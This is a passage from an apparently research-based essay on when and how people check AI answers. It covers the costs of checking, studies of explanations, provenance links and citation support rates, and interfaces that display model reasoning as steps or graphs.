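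In Ding and colleagues' data, people who had hovered over random citations gave the answer an average trust rating of 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference that was not statistically significant. This suggests that people who saw an irrelevant address stopped trusting the answer more because it had a source. If so, at least some of those hovers were real checks, though the people who hovered chose to do so and may have been less trusting from the start.

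## Why people check or skip

Checking an AI answer takes time, and users spend most of that time on answers that turn out to be right, so skipping a source can be sensible. Let p be the chance that the answer is wrong, d the chance that a check would reveal the error, L the loss the user avoids by catching it, and c the time and effort of checking.

Someone who accepts the answer unchecked loses p × L on average. Someone who checks pays c and still loses p × (1 − d) × L on average, because some errors get through. Checking is the better choice when

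p × d × L > c

Suppose that 5% of answers are wrong, a check catches 60% of errors, and each missed error causes an hour of rework. A check then saves an average of 0.05 × 0.6 × 60 = 1.8 minutes of rework. That justifies a 30-second look at a highlighted passage, but not a three-minute search through a document. If a missed error caused ten hours of rework, a check would save 18 minutes on average, and both would be worth doing.

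This version leaves out false alarms. If checking also makes the user reject 2% of right answers, and each takes an hour to redo, the check saves about 1.1 fewer minutes on average (0.95 × 0.02 × 60). The 30-second check still saves slightly more time than it takes.

People describe weighing similar things when they decide whether to check an answer, though they don't calculate explicitly before clicking on a link. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study of how people handle false AI output, quotes a participant who was more likely to verify an answer when a mistake would matter more, when their own knowledge didn't help them judge the answer, and when the answer seemed illogical.

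### Cheaper checks can be worse checks

A layer that takes the user straight to the relevant passage lowers c, but it can also lower d if the system picks only passages that agree with its answer. The table compares three checks using invented values and the same 5% error rate.

| | Searching the document | Passage chosen fairly | Passage chosen to support the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of checking (minutes) | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
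| Chance of revealing an error | 60% | 60% | 10% |
| Average gain if an error costs 1 hour | −1.2 | 1.3 | −0.2 |
| Average gain if an error costs 10 hours | 15 | 17.5 | 2.5 |

Reading the one-sided passage isn't worth even 30 seconds when an error wastes an hour. It is worth reading when an error wastes ten hours, but a user who reads it instead of searching the document gives up most of the benefit. Users who don't realise that the passage is one-sided are likely to skip the search, because they think they have already checked.

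*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) reports a similar result. Participants judged AI answers using the source document as a PDF, and some also got an explanation written by a language model. Those with the explanation accepted more answers, trusted the AI more, and were worse at detecting errors than those with only the PDF. The researchers suggest that people accepted the easy answer when validating it was hard. The explanation may have made checking feel unnecessary without making errors easier to see.

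### Explanations that persuade

Experiments from before chatbots became common found that explanations can persuade people without helping them to check. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, ran studies with 1,626 people on three tasks. Participants judged whether each of 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews was positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The researchers chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person (84% for the reviews and 65% for the LSAT questions). Participants earned a bonus for doing better than the AI.

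Everyone who had help saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in a review or gave a short argument for an LSAT answer. On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time without help, 89% with the recommendation and confidence score, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of the recommended verdict. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either.

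That flat average combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and LSAT questions, an explanation of the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they accepted its answer more often in both cases. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues think this may be because most of the AI's mistakes on that task were obvious to people. Participants learned whether they were right after every review, so they could notice these mistakes and stop deferring to the AI.

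One version also highlighted words that supported the opposite verdict. In the researchers' example, a review opens positively and ends negatively. If only the opening is highlighted, a reader can stop there and miss the ending. In a pilot study, showing both sides reduced the harm when the AI was wrong but also reduced the benefit when it was right. In the main study, showing both sides made no significant difference to overall accuracy. Showing unfavourable evidence can raise d, but people still have to work out which side is right.

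### Mazes with visible mistakes

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued that the explanations tested in earlier experiments saved people hardly any work. Bansal's participants took about 17 seconds to judge a review, so highlighted words could not save them much time. On harder tasks, following the explanation was often as hard as doing the task. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) gives the example of a reading test in which studying the AI's summary and explanation was as demanding as reading the passage.

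Vasconcelos and colleagues varied the effort required by using mazes with four possible exits, only one of which was reachable. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions it also drew its path on the maze, and whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. The mazes were grids of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares.

| What the researchers varied | Participants | Effect on overreliance, or on the explanation's value |
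|---|---|---|
| Maze size, with or without the drawn path | 340 | The path reduced overreliance only in the largest mazes |
| Drawn path or written directions ("left, up, right…") | 340 | Overreliance was higher with written directions |
| How clearly the path showed the mistake | 286 | The clearer the mistake, the lower the overreliance |
| Bonus for each correct maze ($0.01 or $0.50) | 114 | The larger bonus reduced overreliance |
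| Pay people would give up to get the explanation | 76 | They gave up more for help with harder mazes, and more for a drawn path than for written directions |

(The second and third rows reuse some participants from earlier rows. There were 731 people in all.)

These results fit the inequality well. Written directions were no better than no explanation, presumably because following them square by square took about as much effort as solving the maze. Drawing the path lowered c, and raising the bonus raised L. In the researchers' statistical models, drawing the path had a larger estimated effect (2.47) than raising the bonus (0.93), even though the larger bonus was fifty times the smaller one. Making a check easier may therefore do more to encourage checking than telling people how much it matters.

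In the clearest design, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong suggestion. But only 15 people saw this version, with about three wrong suggestions each, so it would have been easy to miss a true acceptance rate of a few per cent for wrong suggestions.

The researchers conclude that people choose strategically whether to engage with an explanation. The maze-size results could have a simpler cause. People may have tried to solve the large mazes, failed, and then taken the AI's suggestion. The bonus results are better evidence of choice, because each participant saw the same kind of help under both bonuses and relied on it less when more money was at stake.

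Vasconcelos and colleagues also used ideal explanations for the AI's answers. A wrong answer always came with a visibly broken path, so d was close to 1 for anyone who looked carefully. Real explanations often lack such a sign. In the aquarium example, an estimated youth price looks just like a real one unless the interface marks it as an estimate.

A long reasoning trace is probably more like the maze study's written directions than its drawn path. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) present their experiment with 559 people as a test of whether the maze result extends to such traces. They state the prediction as effortful explanations reducing inappropriate reliance, which is the reverse of what Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted. The result roughly fits the original prediction, since people who saw a full trace solved fewer logic problems than people who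 saw only the answer. However, the full traces came from a different model, so the experiment doesn't cleanly test the effect of the effort of checking. A later section covers the experiment in full.

### When there is no quick check

Fok and Weld (2023) argue more generally in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps people make decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. Their standard for success is *complementary performance*, in which a person and an AI together do better than either would alone.

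In five of 29 comparisons from earlier studies, the explanation let people verify the AI's recommendation, and all five produced complementary performance. Of the 24 comparisons where it did not, only three produced complementary performance, and in those three, people did just as well when they saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, and some cases are debatable. One of the five successes is a trivia experiment by Feng and Boyd-Graber. Bansal and colleagues, including Fok and Weld, had earlier listed a Quiz Bowl study by Feng among those without complementary performance, because the AI outplayed even top players.

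Fok and Weld compare a good explanation to the solution of a computer science problem that may take extremely long to solve but whose answer is quick to check. A path through a maze is quick to check, as is a passage from a trusted source saying that Einstein was born in Ulm. Highlighted words in a film review don't allow a quick check of whether the review is positive, because it can praise the special effects and still be negative overall, so the reader has to read the rest anyway.

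Even in a maze, users can check only some of the AI's answers. If the AI's path runs into a wall, the user knows that this path fails, but another path to the same exit may exist. If the question is which of three exits is closest, one valid path doesn't settle it. Fok and Weld conjecture that people would need to see the shortest path to each exit.

The same limits apply to ordinary questions. The aquarium's price page can confirm what a pass costs, but it can't rule out a cheaper offer elsewhere. If the family asks for the cheapest way to visit, a useful second layer would show the alternatives the agent compared. If the agent reports that it found no youth price, no single passage can prove that none exists. A list of the pages it searched is more useful, although it shows only where the agent looked.

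Some answers can't be checked yet. Nobody can confirm today whether a defendant will commit another crime, so d is close to zero however clear the explanation is. The user then has to decide whether to rely on the AI at all. Fok and Weld suggest judging this by whether the AI could be expected to outperform the person, rather than by how a single case turned out. By the usual definition, a person who follows an AI that is right 99.999% of the time has overrelied on it in the rare case where it is wrong. Fok and Weld disagree, and they seem right when the answer can't be checked. In such cases, showing the AI's past accuracy on similar questions may be more useful than showing its reasoning.

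### Deciding before the click

People have to decide whether a check is worthwhile before they know what it will reveal. They rely on information scent, the cues on a link or button, to estimate what a click will yield and how much work it will take. These cues shape their guesses about d and c in the inequality, and sometimes p.

Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Attribution Gradients* that an ordinary citation has little scent because a bracketed number rarely conveys what evidence the source contains. The reader may open a 20-page paper to find one sentence, and that sentence may only cite another paper that the reader then has to find. After a few such searches, a reader will reasonably expect the next link not to be worth opening, even if it would lead straight to an error.

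Their interface gives the reader cues before they open anything. It splits a sentence into separate claims and shows how many excerpts support or contradict each one, and whether a source offers its own evidence or cites someone else's. A reader who sees that two excerpts contradict a claim has a reason to doubt it and an idea of what a click would show. The next section covers the experiment on this design.

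A cue about how likely the AI is to be wrong can also help people choose which answers to check. In Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment with medical questions, people who saw an uncertainty score for each reasoning step clicked on links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no uncertainty scores. They also searched the web less often (for 25% of questions, compared with 34%), but their searches were selective. They searched for 34% of the questions the AI got wrong and 16% of those it got right. The group without uncertainty scores showed no significant difference of this kind.

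If the scores led people to skip pointless searches, skipping was the right choice under the inequality. Yet accuracy was about 65% in both groups. The questions were hard enough that a search may often not have settled them. One participant reported verifying carefully and feeling very confident, but got half the answers wrong.

### Trust, charm and habit

The inequality describes what people should do if they know the four quantities, but they often misjudge p and sometimes don't consider it at all. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least weekly. They described 936 tasks and reported thinking critically in 59% of them. They were less likely to do so when they had more confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, and more likely when they had more confidence in their own.

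Both results fit the account. People who are confident in the AI estimate p to be low, and people who know a subject can check faster and spot more errors. The obstacles participants described also fit. Some didn't realize the output needed checking, some lacked time or didn't see checking as part of their job, and some were working in unfamiliar fields where they couldn't easily improve the AI's response. Microsoft Research, where most of the team worked, adds that people may review output less critically when they see a task as low-stakes.

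But the survey can't show whether anyone was checking too little, because Lee and colleagues did not measure whether the AI's output was right. Some of the confident people may have learned from experience that the AI was reliable for their task. All the answers were self-reported, and the researchers had first shown participants examples of critical thinking, which may have prompted them to remember more of it.

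In the survey, only 23 participants described looking at sources the AI had cited, while 114 described comparing its output with outside sources. Some of their tools may not have cited any sources. Still, a layered interface that offers only its own sources supports a less common way of checking.

In Kelley and colleagues' survey, 70% of people said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. That belief sets a rough average for p but doesn't help anyone decide which answer to doubt. Trust was also linked to things other than accuracy. People who found generative AI very or extremely useful had about 21 times the odds of trusting its results as people who didn't find it useful, after the researchers controlled for whether people used it for work or personal tasks, how familiar they were with it, and how excited or concerned they felt about it. But a tool that is very useful for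 drafting emails can still get ticket prices wrong.

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) present the strongest recent challenge to the account in *The Decision to Verify*. They gave 199 people six factual questions, such as which country has the most forest per person. A chatbot showed each participant three right answers and three wrong ones. Participants were free to consult other sources, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited. Some always checked and others never did. Whether they checked depended mainly on their existing attitudes to chatbots, including trust, and much less on the answer itself.

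The account can explain some of this. Prior trust is partly an estimate of p, and the wrong answers gave people little reason to revise it, since "French Guiana" sounds as plausible as "Suriname". The experiment also paid £0.10 for each question answered, with no stated bonus for being right, so L was very small. But if people make up their minds before they read an answer, making checks easier will mainly help those already inclined to check.

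Yazan and colleagues also found that a warm, friendly chatbot made people agree more with wrong answers than a neutral one did. Friendliness is unrelated to whether an answer is right, so an accurate estimate of p would not depend on it. Fluent text may have the same effect. They cite an earlier study in which several people considered a chatbot more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable", although most wrong answers also sound reasonable.

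Habit is harder to fit into the inequality. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, 38% of participants said they always verify AI output, 51% said they do so selectively and 11% said they never do. Only the selective group claims to decide case by case. Following a fixed rule can be reasonable, since deciding whether to check also takes effort, but someone who learned the rule on trivial questions may apply it to serious ones.

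People may also copy those around them. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates a population whose members can work alone, use AI unchecked or verify its output. In the simulation, a better option is more likely but never certain, and using AI unchecked becomes more attractive when a person's neighbours do it. For someone choosing only between checking and skipping, the rule comes to

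chance of checking = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ × net gain))

where θ sets how strongly people respond to the gain. With θ at 1 per minute, the 30-second look from the start of this section, which gains 1.3 minutes on average, has a 79% chance of happening. If seeing every colleague skip adds the equivalent of one minute to the appeal of skipping, the chance falls to 57%, although the check is worth as much as before. The numbers are only illustrative, and the simulation is not evidence that offices behave this way. It does show how checking could decline in a group without the AI getting any more accurate.

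## From a claim to the passage that supports it

A *provenance link* connects a piece of AI text to the passage, page or step it came from, so the user doesn't have to search a whole document. The link helps users catch errors only if it leads to the right passage and that passage contains something that would expose a mistake.

### Linking phrases and figures

The simplest case is a summary of a single document. In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) had GPT-4 summarise doctors' notes in plain language, split each summary into short claims, and match the claims to passages in the note. The summary and the note appear side by side, and pointing at a phrase in the summary highlights the matching passage. One summary reported that the doctor had requested tests to monitor a patient's blood pressure, but the linked line in the note described the patient's hypertension as stable.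 A missing link can also suggest an error, because a phrase with no basis in the note may not have one.

Twenty people, most of them from a patient and family advisory council, answered questions about other patients' notes. For some questions, the summary contained a real GPT-4 error, and answering correctly required noticing that the summary and the note disagreed. Participants got 28 of 40 such answers right with links and 5 of 40 without them. When the summaries had no errors, participants got 90% right with links and 75% without them, a smaller difference that was not statistically significant.

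The links can be wrong. Medical experts checked 159 of them and found 129 completely correct, 18 slightly off in meaning and 12 incorrect, mostly because the summary was wrong. A reader who doesn't read the highlighted passage may still take the highlight as confirmation. The experts took 10 to 25 minutes per note to correct the summaries and links by hand, although a typical note had only 300 words.

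*Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to avoid most of this matching when the source is a table of data. The model writes the name of the data field that holds a figure, instead of the figure itself, and ordinary software fills in the value. Readers can then point at any of these figures to see which field it came from. The model can still choose the wrong field, but in a test on basketball reports, more than 99% of its references were right.

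Sixty people then judged whether basketball reports matched a table of statistics. The researchers had planted an error in about half the reports by swapping one field for another with a similar value. In a practice example, the report credited Stephen Curry with 38 points when he had scored 37. Pointing at the 38 showed that it was his team's three-point shooting percentage.

| | Phrase links in medical summaries with errors | Symbolic references in basketball reports |
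|---|---|---|
| Minutes per question or report, without and with links | 2.9 and 1.8 | 2.5 and 2.0 |
| Confidence | No significant difference | Slightly higher with links (4.63, compared with 4.44 out of 5) |
| Accuracy, without and with links | 12.5% and 70% | No difference |

Both kinds of link saved time, but only the phrase links helped people catch errors. One likely reason is that the tasks differed. The basketball participants had to look for a mismatch in every report, and the table was beside the text in both versions. Links could speed up that search, but people willing to spend longer could do it without them. One participant said of working without links, "it just took longer to find each piece of data". The medical participants instead had to answer a question about a patient. The plain-language summary seemed to answer it, so without links they may have had little reason to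 struggle through the note.

Participants in the medical study also read one of their own notes, with no set questions to answer. Most used the links to understand the note or navigate it, and only two used them mainly to check the summary.

Symbolic references protect only the figures, so a model can still name the wrong company as larger even when both companies' figures are correct. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues saw errors of this kind. The method could still help with the aquarium passes. If the agent had to refer to a field for the youth price but had never found one, the software would print "undefined" in place of the price. But the model could also type an estimate as ordinary text, so the interface would need to highlight figures that have no reference.

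### Following a claim through several papers

Answers to scientific questions are harder to check, because the cited papers may disagree and some only repeat what others found. Kambhamettu and colleagues designed attribution gradients, the interface with evidence counts described in the previous section, to help readers check such answers. The interface works on answers from OpenSciLM, which answers questions using open-access papers, and uses GPT-5.1 to analyse the sources.

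When the reader clicks on a cited sentence, the model first splits it into claims that can be tested separately. "Omega-3 improves thinking and reduces inflammation in elderly people" becomes two claims, because a study might support one and not the other. The model can miss claims when it does this. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, gave the same job to a different model and checked its work on 100 AI summaries. Fewer than 2% of the claims it extracted were faulty, but it missed about 17% of the facts. In an interface like this one, a missed fact would never get checked, and the reader wouldn't know it had been left out. Attribution gradients also skip sentences without a citation, which may be the ones that most need checking.

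Next, the model copies passages relevant to each claim. It searches all the papers the answer cites, because papers cited for other sentences often contain relevant evidence. It reads them in pieces of up to 10,000 characters, so it could copy a result but miss a limitation stated many pages later. It is also instructed to leave out weak or ambiguous evidence, which keeps the list short but can make an unclear question look more settled than it is.

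The model then labels each passage as supporting or contradicting the claim, and as first-hand evidence or a second-hand report. A doctoral student reviewed 113 passages from the experiment and agreed with every "contradicting" label. The student agreed with about 74% of the "supporting" labels, and thought most of the other passages with that label were relevant but gave no specific evidence. A count of 20 supporting passages might therefore include about five that only discuss the topic.

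The labels for first-hand and second-hand evidence were much less reliable. Only 36% of the supporting passages labelled first-hand reported original data or results, while 40% contained theory, synthesis or interpretation. Of those labelled second-hand, 47% referred to other sources. Readers can often spot a second-hand passage by its citation, but theory that the model has labelled first-hand is harder to notice.

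*Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how second-hand evidence can mislead. A short 1980 letter reported that addiction was rare among hospital patients who received narcotics and had no history of addiction. Later works have cited it more than 1,700 times, often as evidence that opioids are not addictive. A 2017 analysis found that fewer than 20% of the citations mentioned that the letter covered only hospital patients. Someone checking an AI's claim that opioids are not addictive against one of these later papers could find a sentence that seems to confirm it, and would have to open the letter to see that it covered only hospital patients.

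When the reader opens a passage in an attribution gradient, the paper appears at that passage, with the text highlighted and its relation to the claim explained. The highlighting depends on finding the model's excerpt in the paper, so it can fail if the model changed the wording or if the file contains only page images. A wrong explanation is a more serious problem, because a reader who takes in the explanation and skims the passage is relying on the model again. The explanation is also AI-generated, and the student's review did not cover it.

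Finally, if a passage cites other work, the reader can unfold the citation to see up to three excerpts from the original source. The researchers obtained 74.5% of these sources, some only by searching by hand, and a reader would have to find the rest elsewhere. Because every layer starts from the papers in the original answer, an answer that cites one side of a debate will produce one-sided evidence. The researchers suggest that future versions search for evidence on all sides.

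### What readers learned from the evidence

Fifteen students, nearly all of them doctoral or medical students, tried the interface in a laboratory study. Each spent ten minutes with attribution gradients and ten with ChatDOC, a chatbot that answers questions about papers and links to the relevant passages. The researchers loaded ChatDOC with the same sources. In each session, participants reviewed the evidence for one claim, such as whether ChatGPT reduces the diversity of people's ideas, as if preparing to explain it to a colleague. They then rewrote the claim from memory.

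A doctoral student who didn't know which tool each person had used graded the rewritten claims. The average grade was 4.00 with attribution gradients and 2.87 with the chatbot. The claims rewritten with attribution gradients were also more specific, more faithful to the evidence and more often correct, but they did not contain significantly more evidence.

Participants opened a median of two papers with the chatbot, while with attribution gradients they opened passages in their sources a median of 20 times. Chatbot users had to ask for contrary evidence, and only two did. One participant said that scrolling through the chatbot's answers "funneled me into agreement". Attribution gradients displayed contradicting passages automatically. Eight rewritten claims included evidence on both sides, six of them from people using attribution gradients.

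Participants were also asked whether they had come across each of ten pieces of evidence. They answered 51.3% correctly after using attribution gradients and 17.3% after using the chatbot. These scores count "I don't recall" as wrong. Without those responses, about 85% of answers were correct after attribution gradients and about 43% after the chatbot. But the researchers chose the items from the list in attribution gradients, so chatbot users may never have seen many of them. This makes the comparison unfair to the chatbot, as the researchers acknowledge. The recall test is better evidence that people using attribution gradients read the passages rather than just clicking through them.

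The grades are stronger evidence, but they come from one person and cover only two claims. The researchers also prepared the material in advance, partly by hand, because the software is too slow for a live answer engine. They describe this as a way to learn about the upper limit of the design's usefulness. Participants used all parts of the design together, so it is also unclear which parts helped.

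The study's biggest gap as evidence on whether layers help people judge AI answers is that no participant had to accept or reject one. The closest measure was a multiple-choice question about how well the evidence justified the claim, but the paper's findings do not include the results. The researchers also told everyone to review the evidence, whereas people searching for themselves rarely open a source. The study is good evidence that the design helps experienced readers who have already decided to check.

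### Reading a passage or reading an explanation

An interface can also show an explanation, written by a model, of why an answer is right. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) is an early study comparing such explanations with source passages. Eighty people each judged 20 claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. One group saw only the claims, another also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs, and a third saw a short verdict and explanation that ChatGPT had written from the same paragraphs.

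| | Claim only | Wikipedia passages | ChatGPT's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 59% | 73% | 74% |
| Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | 61% | 79% | 87% |
| Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong | 49% | 54% | 35% |
| Minutes per claim | – | 2.53 | 1.01 |

Overall, people with explanations were about as accurate as people with the passages, and took less than half the time. But they did worse with a wrong explanation than with no help. They also spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on claims with right ones, which suggests they weren't noticing the difference. Of two other groups, one saw arguments on both sides and the other saw the passages and explanation together. Both changes reduced overreliance, but neither made people more accurate overall than the passages alone.

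The 2023 version of ChatGPT gave the wrong verdict on 22% of these claims. A better model would produce fewer wrong explanations, so explanations would probably look better in the overall figures. That wouldn't help a person who gets a wrong explanation, especially if the wrong ones had also become more convincing.

Kim and colleagues' larger, preregistered experiment used hard questions and varied explanations and sources separately. The last two columns of the table, calculated from its results, show how often people would answer correctly if the AI were right 50% or 90% of the time and people kept behaving the same way.

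| What came with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Correct if AI is right 50% of the time | Correct if AI is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, but adding an explanation to the sources reduced that benefit. By these figures, adding the explanation would still improve overall accuracy if the AI were right more than about 57% of the time. A designer who cares most about rare, harmful errors might reasonably leave the explanation out or put it below the sources. Kim and colleagues also suggest placing sources above explanations.

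These percentages shouldn't be applied to other questions, because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot study participants answered correctly. Even without an explanation or sources, participants found the wrong answers more believable than the right ones. Although sources helped on average, 189 of the 308 participants never opened one.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. For example, when asked whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, the AI answered yes, but its explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People agreed with these three answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when the explanation for a wrong answer was consistent. The researchers had not planted the contradictions, so the three questions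 may have differed from the rest in other ways too. Kim and colleagues propose software that finds and highlights such contradictions for readers.

### Citations that do not support the text

The sources in Kim and colleagues' experiment were all real, relevant and mostly accurate, but ordinary users can't count on that. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches on Google over 40 days in March and April 2026, and 7,583 of them produced an AI summary. A language model split the summaries into 98,020 claims and compared each with the text of the pages its summary cited. The model found no clear support for 11.0% of the claims.

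In most of these cases (7.0% of all claims), none of the cited pages mentioned the claim. A page contradicted the claim for 2.7% of claims, and the pages conflicted with each other for 1.4%. One summary said that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, although its source said the spacecraft would loop around it without entering orbit. Only 42% of summaries had support for every claim, so the unsupported claims were not limited to a few bad summaries.

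The true rate could be lower because the researchers did not collect pages from social media and video sites. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the summaries that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather pages had also often changed by the time the researchers saved them. But the rate could be higher for readers who open only the link beside a claim, because the study counted a claim as supported if any page cited in the summary backed it up.

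Human reviewers examined 60 of the model's negative verdicts and agreed with all of them. But they used the references the model had matched to each claim, so they might not have noticed support that the model had missed elsewhere.

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, found a much worse rate for health questions. In September 2026, they submitted 3,611 realistic questions to Google and checked whether the cited pages supported each statement. After correcting for errors by their checking software, they estimated that the pages supported 56.7% of cited statements (uncertainty range 45.3% to 68.6%). Of all statements, 20.8% were factual but had no citation. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. Google's summary included advice to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages gave.

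Xu and colleagues had found support for 94.8% of claims about health, so the two studies got very different results for the same product and subject. This is probably partly because they used different questions. Agnoli and colleagues took theirs from a test of medical chatbots, and many were long and complicated, while Xu and colleagues used popular searches and had only 74 health summaries. Length can't fully explain the difference, because Agnoli and colleagues' main conclusions held for shorter questions. Agnoli and colleagues also tested each statement against its own citations, which is a stricter standard and closer to what a reader does when following a link.

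An unsupported statement may still be true. Agnoli and colleagues also graded the summaries against criteria that doctors had written, and found no relationship between the share of supported statements and a summary's medical quality. Summaries without any citations scored about as well as those with citations. One possible reason, which a later section discusses, is that the system finds citations after forming the answer. A user who opens a cited page and doesn't find the claim there knows the citation is bad, but has to look elsewhere to check whether the claim is false.

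An interface could make this comparison and mark unsupported statements in the first layer, but the marks would have to be accurate. In a sample of 100 statements, Agnoli and colleagues' software classified 46 as unsupported, but human coders thought 16 of those had support. If a third of the warnings are false alarms, users may soon stop looking at them.

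## Written reasoning shown as steps, trees and graphs

A provenance link can't expose a mistake that the model makes after reading its sources correctly. If the aquarium agent finds every price but multiplies by three visits instead of four, the links all lead to the right prices but the savings figure is still wrong. To find that kind of error, a user has to look at the reasoning, and many products show only part of it.

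### What chat products let users open

In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) compared what seven companies showed in their chat products and through their programming interfaces (APIs) for developers in March 2026.

| Company and example model | Chat product | API |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Summary | Summary |
| Google, Gemini 3 | Summary | Summary |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Summary | Full trace |
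| xAI, Grok 3 and 4 | Summary | Nothing |
| DeepSeek, R1 | Full trace | Full trace |
| Qwen, Qwen3 and 3.5 | Full trace | Full trace |
| Mistral, Magistral | Full trace | Full trace |

These companies have since released newer models. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought* (Conklin and North, 2026) reports a similar divide among APIs, based on developer documentation consulted in September 2026. OpenAI offered summaries but kept the reasoning text unreadable, while the Chinese models Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3 returned their reasoning text.

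A summary here means the company's rewording of the model's reasoning. It is quicker to read than the full trace and leaks less sensitive material. But it can leave out the step where the model went wrong, and the user can't tell when that has happened.

Most people may not review a model's reasoning. Pang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Reasoning*, asked 16 people who used chatbots at least weekly how often they reviewed it. Nine said they did so for one to three answers in ten, and two said they never did. The sample is tiny, but the participants volunteered for a study about reasoning, so the general public probably reviews it even less often.

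### From a paragraph to a diagram

Researchers have tried to make the reasoning easier to check by changing its layout. One of the examples in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* is a bathroom with 10 six-inch tiles along its width and 20 along its length. The question asks for the area in square feet, and the right answer is 50. Suppose the model makes one mistake and divides by 10 instead of 12 when it converts the length to feet. In plain text, its reasoning might read:

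> The width is 10 × 6 = 60 inches and the length is 20 × 6 = 120 inches. Converting to feet, the width is 60 ÷ 12 = 5 feet and the length is 120 ÷ 10 = 12 feet. The area is therefore 5 × 12 = 60 square feet.

The step-by-step version keeps the question and a short list of its facts (10 tiles, 20 tiles, 6 inches each) in a panel on the left. The panel on the right shows one step at a time, with forward and back buttons. Each quantity has its own colour wherever it appears.

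1. Width in inches: 10 × 6 = 60
2. Length in inches: 20 × 6 = 120
3. Width in feet: 60 ÷ 12 = 5
4. Length in feet: 120 ÷ 10 = 12
5. Area: 5 × 12 = 60

The graph version draws each quantity as a box and each operation as a line between boxes:

```
10 tiles --(× 6)--> 60 in  --(÷ 12)--> 5 ft  --+

+--(multiply)--> 60 sq ft
20 tiles --(× 6)--> 120 in --(÷ 10)--> 12 ft --+
```

A fourth version writes the steps as lines of simple program code and lists the current value of each variable beside them.

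Layout helps most with errors that break a visible pattern. In the graph, the two conversions sit one above the other, so a reader can see that they differ before doing any arithmetic. If the model had divided by 10 both times, the graph would look regular, and the reader would have to remember how many inches are in a foot to catch the error.

To build these displays, the researchers had a language model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) tag the facts, steps, formulas, calculations and variables in each solution. A second call to a model then put the tagged material into a fixed template for each format. This kept the content the same across formats, so that any difference in people's performance would come from the display.

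The researchers already knew which step was wrong, and a tag marked it so that the conversion would keep the error. An ordinary chatbot's reasoning has no such tag. A model that turns a flawed solution into a diagram could silently fix the mistake, drop it or add another, and the user would then be checking something other than the original reasoning.

### Finding planted errors

The researchers tested the four formats on 125 undergraduates at two American universities. Each student saw one format and judged ten solutions to school mathematics problems. Each solution had four to seven steps. If students thought a solution was wrong, they also had to name the step containing the error, a task known as *error localisation*. There was no time limit.

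| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Wrong step identified | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Step by step | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Program code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

All three interactive formats beat plain text on both measures of accuracy by statistically significant margins. The first column is weak evidence, though, because nine of the ten solutions were wrong. A student who marked every solution "incorrect" without reading it would have scored 90%, higher than any of the four groups. A format could therefore raise the score just by making people more suspicious. The experiment can't rule this out because each student saw only one correct solution, which gives roughly 31 judgements of correct solutions per format, too few for a good estimate of how often people rejected them.

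The second column is much better evidence, because marking every solution "incorrect" doesn't identify the wrong step, and picking a step at random would be right only 14% to 25% of the time. It isn't clear whether the percentages cover all wrong solutions or only those students marked as wrong, but the graph is 19 points ahead of plain text either way.

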